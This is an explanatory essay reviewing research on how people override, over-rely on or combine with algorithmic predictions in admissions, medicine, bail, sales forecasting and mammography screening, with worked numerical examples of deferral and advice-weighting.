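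In a recent field experiment on university admissions, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two equally accurate models that placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Admissions officers at a selective American university saw one model's score, chosen at random, for each of 19,545 applications. Showing officers the more favourable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission.

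This is reassuring for anyone who worries that an arbitrary choice between two models will decide people's futures. But the officers may have given the score very little weight, and so also ignored whatever was useful in it. The experiment doesn't show whether they chose better students, and Lee and colleagues argue that admissions have no single correct answer to check against.

### Physicians who depart from guidelines and predicted risk

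Medical studies often examine departures from a rule or model that the physician didn't have on her screen. In *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020) studied treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. Blood thinners prevent strokes but cause bleeding, so guidelines recommend them for patients who score high enough on a points-based measure of stroke risk. Physicians in the American veterans' health system followed the guideline more closely once they began to mention the score in their notes, but still often departed from it.

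The researchers used data from randomised trials to estimate which kinds of patient gain most from treatment. Physicians' departures from the guideline did not match those differences, and stricter adherence would have prevented more strokes than making more physicians aware of the guideline. The comparison covers only the characteristics that the trials recorded. A physician who withholds the drug because her patient keeps falling may be right, and the trials might not show it. But such unrecorded reasons would have to be common to justify the departures as a whole.

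Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, compared emergency physicians' decisions to test for heart attack with a model's predictions. Physicians tested many patients whose predicted risk was low, and the tests rarely led to useful treatment. They also left some high-risk patients untested, and these patients went on to have heart problems or die at high rates. As in the bail studies, the researchers checked their results with a natural experiment, based on differences in testing rates between shifts.

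A different threshold for testing can't explain both overtesting and undertesting. A physician who fears lawsuits, or whose hospital earns money from each test, would test too many patients of every kind, while one who wants to save money would test too few. A physician who makes both errors must be ranking patients wrongly. Mullainathan and Obermeyer suggest that physicians rely on too simple a picture of risk and give too much weight to typical symptoms such as chest pain. Paying physicians less for each test could therefore do harm by discouraging tests for patients who need them as well as for those who don't.

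### Sales forecasts that people adjust

Sales forecasting is easier to study because the company eventually learns how much it sold, whichever forecast it used. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four supply-chain companies for *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*. Software made the first forecast, and a planner could then change it. In three of the four companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help, but small ones often made the forecast worse. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, which more often went in the wrong direction.

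Some algebra shows how an adjustment can fail. Let e be the outcome minus the software's forecast, and a the planner's adjustment. The squared error changes by

(e − a)² − e² = a² − 2ae

An upward adjustment therefore helps only if e is greater than a/2. If a planner raises a forecast of 1,000 units to 1,200, she improves it only if sales exceed 1,100. She can correctly predict that sales will exceed 1,000 and still make the forecast less accurate. If her adjustments are unrelated to the software's errors, and those errors average zero, each adjustment adds a² to the squared error on average.

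Large and small changes probably differ because planners make large ones when they know of something specific, such as a promotion or a lost customer, and small ones out of habit. Upward changes may reflect hope, or pressure from the sales department. Both explanations fit the data, but the forecasts don't record why a planner made each change.

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, averaged managers' forecasts with those of statistical models instead of letting managers adjust the models' forecasts. In five business settings, such as predicting catalogue sales of fashion items, giving each forecast half the weight worked better than relying on either alone. By the optimal-weight formula, equal weights are best only when both forecasts have errors of the same size, but a company that doesn't know which forecaster is better may still do well with equal weights.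 They also limit the manager's influence, since the final forecast differs from the model's by only half as much as hers does.

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) tested the effect of letting merchants at a car parts retailer override a tool that helped decide what to stock. The overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6%, but they helped for products in their growth stage. A new part has little sales history for a model to learn from, while a merchant may know which cars will soon need it. The overrides lost money on older products, for which the tool had plenty of data.

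### Four features of the reviewer's job

The conditions in which people work might explain these results, so the table compares four of them across the fields. The studies document most of the table's content on information and the burden of an override, but much of its content on feedback and incentives is inferred from the nature of each job.

| | Information outside the model | Feedback | Effort needed to override | Fit between incentives and aim |
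|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child protection | The caller's account | Weak for families nobody visits | Supervisor's approval for flagged cases in Allegheny; a team decision in Colorado | Probably good |
| Student advising | Conversations with the student | Grades every term | None, since advisers choose the action | Probably good |
| Hiring | The interview | Quick departures, but recruiters rarely manage the people they hire | Low | Doubtful, since recruiters may favour people they like |
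| Heart attack testing | The patient's appearance and account | Weak for patients sent home untested | Low | Mixed, because of payment and fear of lawsuits |
| Sales forecasting | Promotions and customers' plans | Sales figures for every forecast | Low | Mixed, because of pressure for optimistic figures |

Reviewers in every field can see unrecorded information, so access to it alone doesn't separate good overrides from bad ones. The information also has to be relevant to the outcome. A report that a parent hit a child yesterday is plainly relevant to whether the child is safe, but a friendly interview may reveal little about whether someone will still be at a call centre in four months. The retail experiment supports this idea most strongly because it compares the same merchants at the same company. It shows that their overrides did better for newer products, and it is reasonable to infer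 that this was because the merchants knew more than the tool about those products.

Prompt feedback alone isn't enough, since forecasters learn the true sales figures and still raise their forecasts too often. It is less clear whether feedback is necessary. The Colorado teams chose better with the score, even though they usually heard nothing more about a family they didn't visit unless someone reported it again. But they improved because the score gave them better information when they made each decision, not because they learned over time.

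The idea that effort discourages careless overrides fits the forecasting results if planners make small adjustments because typing a new number is easy. It also fits Allegheny County, where screeners had to persuade a supervisor before dismissing a flagged case. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect it. Suppose a caseworker for homeless families has one override and two decisions left. She should use the override now only if the gain exceeds what she can expect from saving it for the next case. If half of all cases offer no gain and the other half offer an average gain of 10, that threshold is 5. With unlimited overrides, she would make one whenever she saw any gain, even if she was mistaken.

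Records from St. Louis show that caseworkers respond to scarcity. They shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when places in it had recently become free, and overrode more often on Mondays and early in the financial year. But these "overrides" are departures from a rule that the researchers reconstructed from past assignments, and staffing or intake schedules could produce the same calendar pattern. The records also don't show whether overrides were better when caseworkers made fewer of them. Making overrides take more effort could just as easily stop a tired screener from making a correction that a child needs.

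Incentives are the least certain of the four. Hoffman and colleagues can't tell a manager who prefers people like herself from one who sincerely misjudges applicants, because both hire people who leave early. The difference matters to a firm, since better training might help the second manager but not the first. Bail judges were more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before an election, which is clearer evidence that self-interest affects overrides.

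None of these studies randomly varied one of the four features while keeping the others fixed, and with only five fields to compare, several explanations fit equally well. Hiring differs from child protection in what the reviewer sees, what she stands to gain and whether anyone checks her decision, so comparing the two can't show which difference matters. A forecasting department could easily test one feature by asking a random half of its planners to write a sentence explaining each adjustment. If the extra effort discourages careless changes, those planners should make fewer small adjustments, and the ones they still make should be more accurate.

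## How seeing a prediction changes the reviewer's judgement

Physicians may know things about their patients that a model doesn't, but showing them the model's prediction changes how they make decisions as well as giving them more information. The prediction can change what a physician looks for, how much she trusts her own judgement and what she stands to lose by being wrong. Some of these effects make reviewers follow a model too closely, while others make them ignore it.

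### Following a model that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. Its clearest estimate of the bias comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

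| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares ratings made after right and wrong suggestions, without a no-suggestion baseline, so part of each gap may come from right suggestions improving accuracy. The researchers also made up the suggestions, so the study doesn't show how often a real tool would mislead people.

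Explaining an AI's advice may not protect reviewers from its mistakes. Applied Radiology's *Study Says Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* describes an experiment in which physicians diagnosed chest X-rays using AI advice that came with either a local explanation, about the particular image, or a global one, about how the system works in general. When the advice was correct, physicians were right 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was incorrect, they were right 23.6% and 26.1% of the time, respectively. If these figures held elsewhere, local explanations would gain 7.5 points over global ones on correct advice and lose 2.5 on incorrect advice, so they would give higher overall accuracy with any AI that is right more than a quarter of the time. But they seem to do this by making physicians agree with the AI more readily, which doesn't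 help them catch its mistakes.

Noticing that a system has stopped working is a harder task. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 48 people whom they call physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers first told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, which gave participants another clue that something was wrong.

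Participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first of four blocks to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI, which scored 90%. In the other three they did better than the AI but worse than people did without it. Unaided accuracy was measured by having half the participants, chosen at random, record their own answer before they saw the recommendation. The accuracy of those first answers didn't fall significantly from block to block.

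Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. This is odd, because participants had rejected nearly six of the AI's last ten recommendations. Their accuracy in that last block was 58%, and they could be right only by disagreeing with the AI.

Schlicker and colleagues expected participants who judged each recording before seeing the AI's recommendation to resist bad recommendations better, but they were right on only 52% of the last ten recordings, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. Self-doubt may explain this, since their confidence in their first answers fell over the experiment although the answers were no less accurate. Across both groups, participants' confidence in themselves and their trust in the AI each fell by about 0.35 points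 on a five-point scale, possibly because they blamed themselves about as much as the AI.

The groups differed by just over one recording per person, too little to show that judging first does harm. A collapse from 90% to zero within 40 recordings is also unlike most real faults, and the mismatched pictures may have confused people as well as warned them. Still, the trial gives no evidence that an independent first judgement is enough to protect against a failing system.

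People who monitor automated systems may also intervene at the wrong times. According to Lee and colleagues, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Their paper's title, *Putting a human in the loop: Increasing uptake, but decreasing accuracy of automated decision-making*, gives the overall result. A correction helps most when a recommendation is far from the truth. Monitors who leave those alone and adjust the better ones can easily make the system worse, even while their presence makes other people more willing to use it.

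### Rejecting a model after it errs

In their 2015 paper *Algorithm aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people discount an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still outperforms a human forecaster.

Whether this is unreasonable depends on what else the person knows. Take a physician who is wrong about 30% of patients and a model that was wrong about 20% in a test on thousands of similar ones. One more mistake by the model tells her almost nothing, and if she abandons it, she will make half as many errors again. But now imagine that nobody has tested the model properly, and that she thinks it equally likely to have an error rate of 20% or 40%. One mistake raises the probability of the worse rate from 1/2 to 2/3:

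(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 2/3

The model's expected error rate is then 2/3 × 40% + 1/3 × 20%, or about 33%, so she would be right to prefer her own judgement. Aversion is clearly a mistake only when there is good evidence of how well the model performs.

People don't generally dislike advice from algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) report six experiments in which lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This is compatible with Dietvorst and colleagues' finding, which concerns people who have seen the algorithm fail. The six experiments also compared an algorithm's advice with another person's, whereas a reviewer usually has to choose between the model and her own opinion. She may prefer a computer's advice to a stranger's and still prefer her own judgement to either.

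Clinicians can rely on a model's predictions too much or too little. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, ten of 57 studies described over-reliance or related biases, with clinicians sometimes accepting incorrect recommendations. Other studies in the review found that clinicians' trust collapsed after they saw errors, even when the system was performing within its expected range. An average agreement rate can hide both problems. If half of a department's physicians accept every recommendation and the other half dismiss every one, the average will look acceptable, even though the first half will repeat all the model's mistakes and the second will get no benefit from it.

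### Counting the same evidence twice

A reviewer can take a prediction seriously and still combine it badly with what she knows. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), professional radiologists read cases with or without AI predictions, and with or without contextual information such as the patient's clinical history. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not.

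Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, and they treated the predictions as independent of their own information. The second error matters because a radiologist and an AI that look at the same X-ray may be reacting to the same feature in it.

Suppose 20% of similar patients have a disease, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely in patients with the disease as in those without it, so the odds rise to 4 to 4, or 50%. The AI then also predicts disease. If its prediction is based on the same shadow, it adds nothing and the probability stays at 50%. If it is based on separate evidence of the same strength, the odds should rise by another factor of four, to 16 to 4, or 80%.

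The table shows what happens if she always treats the AI's prediction as separate evidence. In the last column she also underweights it, so it multiplies the odds by two instead of four.

| What the AI reacted to | Correct probability | AI treated as independent | AI treated as independent and underweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same shadow | 50% | 80% | 67% |
| Separate evidence | 80% | 80% | 67% |

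A reviewer who makes both errors is too confident when the AI's prediction repeats what she has already seen, and not confident enough when the AI has found something new. Telling her to trust the AI more would correct the second error but make the first worse. She needs to know what the prediction is based on, and she can't tell that from the number alone.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model the same problem mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. One of the model's two main forces is how much information the AI adds beyond what the person already has. If the AI's prediction is based only on the shadow the radiologist has already seen, it adds nothing, and any change she makes to her estimate is a mistake.

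In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) conclude that people respond too little to AI predictions mainly because they are overconfident in their own information, and less because they lack confidence in the AI. If they are right, showing reviewers their own accuracy record will help more than showing them the AI's.

A displayed prediction can also make a reviewer's private information less useful to her. *Does AI Crowd Out Context?* reports another experiment with radiologists and chest X-rays, which compared their assessments with a benchmark based on full information. Without AI, the patient's clinical history brought radiologists closer to the benchmark, most of all in cases where the history was most valuable. In those same cases, seeing the history together with an AI prediction moved them further from the benchmark.

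Some loss of this kind is reasonable, because a patient's history of heart failure adds less if the AI can already detect fluid around his lung from the image. But a fully rational reader wouldn't move away from the right answer after receiving more information. The result is a serious problem for anyone who keeps a physician in the loop to add context, because it suggests that the prediction can interfere with how she uses that context.

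### Giving the model the same weight every time

When people disagree with an algorithm's prediction, they often settle on a number between it and their own. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call this "naïve advice-weighting" in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*. A person averages the two predictions using the same weights in every case, whether or not she has valuable private information about it.

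In a hypothetical example, a planner and an algorithm forecast demand for two products. The algorithm correctly estimates ordinary demand for each at 100 units, while the planner overestimates it at 120. She also knows that one product will have a promotion, which will add 40 units and isn't in the algorithm's data.

| | Product with a promotion | Ordinary product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm's forecast | 100 | 100 |
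| Planner's own forecast | 160 | 120 |
| Average of the two | 130 | 110 |
| Best forecast | 140 | 100 |

The average is too low for the promoted product and too high for the ordinary one. To get both right, she would have to weight her own forecast at two thirds for the first and zero for the second. Because she uses the same weight for both, she follows the algorithm too closely when she has information it lacks and not closely enough when she doesn't.

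Balakrishnan and colleagues asked online participants to predict demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to give the algorithm's prediction the same weight for every product, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, the researchers showed participants which facts the algorithm used, and error fell by 25%. Participants could improve their predictions by knowing what the algorithm had left out, without knowing how it worked.

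A third experiment steered people away from averaging and asked them to adjust the algorithm's prediction using only their private information. This reduced error by 34%. In the example, the planner would start from 100 and add 40 for the promotion, so her overestimate of ordinary demand would not affect the forecast. Physicians would probably find this harder. The planner knows that the algorithm's prediction leaves out the promotion, but a physician who thinks a patient looks unwell may not know whether the patient's blood results already reflect what she noticed.

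### When a recommendation provides cover

A reviewer's decision can change even when her estimate of the risk does not. Albright shows this with a natural experiment in Kentucky, where judges decided bail over the telephone in a few minutes. Before June 2011, the court officer on the line could tell the judge whether a points-based tool rated the defendant's risk as low, moderate or high. A new law then added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone rated low or moderate. The tool still calculated risk in the same way, and a judge could override the recommendation with a few words, such as "flight risk".

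This recommendation appears to have changed judges' decisions even though they already knew the rating, which suggests that recommendations do more than convey information. Across about 131,000 cases, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%. There was no similar change for high-risk defendants, for whom the law made no recommendation.

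To isolate the effect for borderline cases, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the line between moderate and high risk. Those just below it were 6.5 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail before the law and 12.7 points more likely afterwards. The increase of 6.2 points is about 40% of the 16% rate at which defendants just above the line avoided money bail.

This slightly overstates the effect of the recommendation, because the law also required judges to consider the risk rating, which some had previously ignored. Albright estimates that judges had used it in about 80% of cases. If the original gap of 6.5 points came entirely from the rating, it would have been 6.5/0.8, or 8.1 points, with the rating used in every case. Compulsory use of the rating would then explain 1.6 of the 6.2 points. That leaves 4.6 points, or about 30%, for the recommendation, which matches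 the lower end of Albright's range of 30% to 40%.

A further check was limited to defendants who faced only minor charges and had none of the tool's risk factors. Judges could already tell that these defendants were low risk, so the rating gave them little new information. The share of lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation gave judges cover, because if someone they release commits a crime, part of the blame goes to the legislature that recommended release. Suppose a judge gives a weight of 1 to requiring money bail needlessly and a weight of 4 to being blamed for a release that goes wrong. Her threshold for requiring bail is then a risk of 1/5, or 20%. If the recommendation takes away half the blame, her threshold rises to 1/3, and she will release a defendant with a 25% risk although her estimate of his risk hasn't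 changed.

The data fit this account, but they also fit the simpler explanation that judges did what the legislature asked. Lee and colleagues cite an earlier paper by Albright on the same reform, which found that judges were more likely to override the recommendation in favour of harsher conditions for Black defendants than for comparable white defendants.

Recommendations can also make reviewers more cautious. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, model a judge who pays an extra personal cost, Δ, if she overrules a recommendation to jail someone and he then offends. Her threshold for jailing such a defendant becomes

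C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN + Δ)

If a judge gives a mistaken detention a weight of 1 and a mistaken release a weight of 4, she will jail defendants whose risk is above 20%. If a mistaken release carries an extra penalty (Δ) of 5 when it goes against a recommendation to jail, that threshold falls to 10%. Suppose she learns something in court that convinces her a defendant's risk is only 15%. She would release him without a recommendation, but she will jail him if that is the recommendation, so her private information no longer affects the decision. Albright gives an example of the penalty. After a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal, partly because the bail decision had been inconsistent with the risk assessment.

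McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that if users fear overruling a cautious recommendation, the system should give that recommendation less often, and should sometimes make no recommendation when it is unsure. The argument is theoretical and requires the designer to know how large Δ is. It also implies that retraining judges would do little good if the problem is that they expect to be punished for overrides.

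### Decisions that hardly depend on the score

Lee and colleagues' admissions experiment randomly assigned which of two equally accurate models' scores officers saw. The models put 14,305 of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For these applicants, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the estimated chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points (95% range −0.2 to 1.1), from about 4.0% to 4.4%.

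Lee and colleagues conclude that effects larger than about one percentage point are unlikely. But the university admitted only about one applicant in 18, and among applicants on whom the models disagreed, one percentage point is a quarter of the chance of admission. The two scores also differed by only about 1.5 tenths on average across all applicants. The experiment is good evidence that officers didn't follow the scores mechanically, but the scores may still have had a modest influence.

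The experiment measures whether officers' decisions depend on the choice of model, so it gives no evidence that they chose well. An officer who admitted people by lottery and one who judged every application perfectly would look equally independent, because swapping the scores would change neither officer's decisions. A third officer who simply admitted the highest scorers would be very sensitive to the swap, yet she would probably choose better than the lottery.

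In both groups, applicants with higher displayed scores were admitted more often. This doesn't show that the scores influenced officers' decisions, although Lee and colleagues interpret it that way. The models learnt from past applications to predict admission, using grades, essays and other material that officers also read, so high scorers would be admitted more often even if officers never saw the scores.

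Lee and colleagues note that officers may have used the scores but treated small differences as unimportant, so the small effect doesn't necessarily mean that officers ignored the scores. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved early attention, and set no cut-off or recommended decision. Kentucky law specified what judges should do with a given rating. This could explain why judges responded more than admissions officers, but the two settings differ in too many other ways to be sure.

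### Changes over months and years

Most of these experiments cover a short period, but a reviewer may work with the same model for years. If the model rarely makes mistakes, she has less and less reason to look for them.

Suppose a physician notices 90% of a model's errors but also wrongly suspects an error in 10% of the cases it gets right. If the model is wrong about 2 patients in 100, she will doubt it correctly 1.8 times and incorrectly 9.8 times. Only 16% of her doubts are justified, so if she gets feedback, she will learn that the model is usually right when they disagree, and it will make sense for her to stop acting on her doubts. If a fault later makes the model wrong half the time, 45 of her 50 doubts per 100 patients would be justified, but she would dismiss them out of the habit she learnt while the model worked well.

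This may partly explain why some participants lost confidence in their hearing while the AI was failing, though they had seen it work well for only a few minutes. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy physician to detect a fault, since they can monitor many patients at once. A sudden rise in disagreements across a department is much easier to interpret than one physician's doubts about one patient.

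Reliance on predictions doesn't always grow with time. Lee and colleagues note that Virginia judges who received risk scores for sentencing used them less over time. A judge can keep forming her own view of a sentence without the score, whereas a radiologist who sees hundreds of correct suggestions a week may find it harder to keep assessing each image independently.

Reviewers may also lose the skill their judgement depends on. Budzyń and colleagues raised this concern in a 2025 study of physicians at several centres who had worked with AI during colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Schlicker and colleagues cite the study in warning that long reliance on accurate AI may erode diagnostic skill and confidence. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres could explain some of what it found. The heart-sound trial can't test the idea either, because 40 recordings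 are too few for listening skill to fade.

A physician's loss of skill would be hard to see in a hospital's ordinary results. If a model is wrong about 50 of 1,000 patients, a physician who catches 30 of the errors and makes no false corrections raises accuracy from 95% to 98%. If her skill declines and she catches only 20, accuracy falls to 97%, a change few hospitals would notice. The loss would become obvious only when the software failed and she had to make decisions without it.

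Staff who start work with a score on the screen, like newer call screeners in Allegheny County, may never get much practice at judging cases without one. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that making physicians judge each case before they see the AI's answer could help preserve their skills, although it takes more time and didn't improve accuracy in the trial.

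## Arranging the review: which cases, in what order and by how many people

On average, people working with an AI system do better than people working alone, but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. They measured differences in standard deviations, corrected for small samples (g). People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 (95% range 0.45 to 0.61). If scores are normally distributed, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But people with AI fell short of the better of person or AI alone by 0.35 (range 0.18 to 0.52).

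Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons include a score for the AI alone. For the other 91%, nobody can tell whether the AI would have done better without the person.

A 2024 analysis by the same researchers covered 370 results, mostly from older kinds of AI, and found differences of +0.64 and −0.23. The two analyses share hardly any studies, so their agreement is close to independent confirmation.

A small part of the shortfall arises because the researchers choose the better performer as the benchmark after seeing the scores. Suppose people and an AI are equally good, and chance shifts each measured average by about 0.14 standard deviations, which is typical for groups of 50. The higher of the two averages will then be too high by about 0.08 on average, much less than the shortfall of 0.35.

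The results also vary far more than chance would produce, so the average is a poor guide to any particular system. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that measured the person, the algorithm and the two together. The two together did best in 16 of them.

In the 2026 analysis, combinations of a person and an AI did better when the two divided the work, for example by handling different sub-tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

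Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think that such averages are too pessimistic because the experiments rarely let people learn. They re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 analysis. A typical study had one session of 30 tasks, with no practice, and never told participants whether they had been right. Only ten studies gave feedback. In those, people working with AI beat the better of human or AI alone by 0.12, while in the others they fell short of it by 0.17. When the AI also explained its answers, they beat it by 0.30 with feedback and fell short by 0.31 without.

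Neither gain is clearly different from zero, and none of the 74 studies randomly varied whether people got feedback, so the idea is promising but weakly supported. It is also more relevant to some jobs than others. A sales planner soon learns how much the company sold, but a physician who never hears about the patients she sends home is much like the participants who got no feedback. Their average, the worse of the two, may be the right one for her.

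### Handing over the right cases

Deferral is one way to divide the work. The system should hand over a case when

reviewer's expected error + cost of review < model's expected error

Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy cases, which make up 80% of the total, and on 65% of hard ones. The table shows what happens if the hard cases go to a person.

| Who decides the hard cases | Accuracy on easy cases | Accuracy on hard cases | Overall accuracy |
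|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 95% | 65% | 89% |
| A reviewer who is right on 80% of them | 95% | 80% | 92% |
| A reviewer who is right on 60% of them | 95% | 60% | 88% |

The first reviewer doesn't have to be better than the model overall. If she is right on 88% of easy cases, she would score 86.4% alone, but she and the model would reach 92% together.

The cost of review has to be in the same unit as the cost of errors. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error, a hard case costs 0.35 with the model and 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 with the first reviewer, so the system should send it to her. If a review costs a fifth as much, her total rises to 0.40 and the model should keep the case. When some errors are worse than others, the comparison should use expected costs instead of error rates.

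C. K. Chow published an early version of this rule in 1970. With his "reject option", a classifier declines to answer when its most likely answer isn't probable enough, and the cut-off depends on the penalty for declining. The rule doesn't depend on how good the person who takes over is at that kind of case. In 2018, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel addressed this with "learning to defer", which trains the model and the deferral rule together and accounts for the person's likely errors. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag devised a training method that uses records of the expert's decisions. With enough data and a flexible enough model, it produces the best rule.

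The two approaches can choose different cases. Suppose a reviewer has time for only one of two cases. On the first, the model has a 60% chance of being right and she has a 62% chance. On the second, the model has an 80% chance and she has a 95% chance. A rule based only on the model's confidence sends her the first case, which raises the chance of a correct decision by 2 percentage points. A rule that also accounts for her skill sends her the second, which raises it by 15.

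Both estimates have to be accurate, though. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 65% of the cases where its confidence is 65%. Suppose a system sends the reviewer every case where the model's confidence is below 80%. If the model's confidence is 90% on hard cases but it is right on only 65% of them, the reviewer will see none of them, and overall accuracy will stay at 89% however good the reviewer is.

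Using the reviewer's average accuracy can do as much damage, because cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. Suppose she is right on 85% of all cases. If the hospital assumes the same rate for the hard ones, it will expect deferral to raise accuracy to 93%. But if she is right on about 91% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones, deferral will lower accuracy to 88%.

To find out where the reviewer is strong, the hospital needs her unaided judgements on every type of case. Once deferral starts, she no longer sees the easy ones, so the hospital should keep sending her a random sample of them. The sample may also help the hospital notice patients like the man on blood thinners, whom the model rates with high confidence as safe to send home.

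Her accuracy may change too. She might do better with more time for each case, or worse once every case is difficult. McLaughlin and Spiess split the expected loss from a set of recommendations into two parts. The first is the loss if people follow every recommendation and otherwise decide as they did before, which an organisation can estimate from past data. The second comes from how people respond to the new system, and measuring it usually takes an experiment.

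### One radiologist or two

Breast screening suits deferral because nearly all the images are normal and European programmes usually have two radiologists read each one. In Sweden's MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious findings. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI.

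The table compares MASAI with two trials that arranged the review differently. In those two trials, researchers applied the old and new methods to the same women.

| Trial | Who reads the images | Radiologists' workload | Cancers found at screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden (105,934 women) | One radiologist, or two for the highest score, with AI support | 44% lower | 6.4 per 1,000 women, against 5.0 |
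| Spanish trial (31,301 women) | Nobody for low-risk images; two radiologists with AI for the rest | 64% lower | 15% more |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Stockholm (55,581 women) | One radiologist, with AI as the second reader | One initial reading per woman instead of two | 261, against 250 |

The MASAI detection and workload figures come from *Augmentation or erosion?*. Finding more cancers is useful only if fewer go on to cause harm, so the trial's main measure was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. In the final results, published in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio is 0.88, with an uncertainty range of 0.65 to 1.18. The top of that range is below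 1.20, the limit the researchers had set in advance, so they could conclude that screening with AI was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, while specificity stayed at 98.5%. The higher sensitivity doesn't by itself show a benefit, because extra detections raise it even if the cancers would never have caused harm. With about 53,000 women in each group, screening found roughly 74 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer came to light between rounds. The other 60 or so could be cancers that would otherwise have surfaced later, which screening is meant to catch early, or cancers that would never have caused harm.

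An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, favours the more hopeful explanation because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. That is reasonable evidence, but the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths.

MASAI changed both the number of readers and the help they received, so it can't show which change produced the extra detections. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it shows that radiologists do well with this software but not how much they add to it. According to The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, the trial used one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and most of its radiologists were experienced.

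OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the software in the Spanish trial labelled 19,917 of the 31,301 examinations normal with no human review. Every woman also had the standard double reading, according to an abstract on the website of France's Institut national du cancer, so the researchers could check the images the software had cleared.

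Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that the method also increased recalls for further tests by nearly 15%, about the same as the rise in detected cancers. Standard reading recalled 4.8% of women and found 198 cancers, so the AI method found about 30 more cancers and recalled about 220 more women. That is seven to eight extra recalls for each extra cancer, about the same ratio as under standard reading.

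AuntMinnie's *breast ai comparable to radiologist double reading* reports that in Stockholm, one radiologist and an AI found slightly more cancers than two radiologists did.

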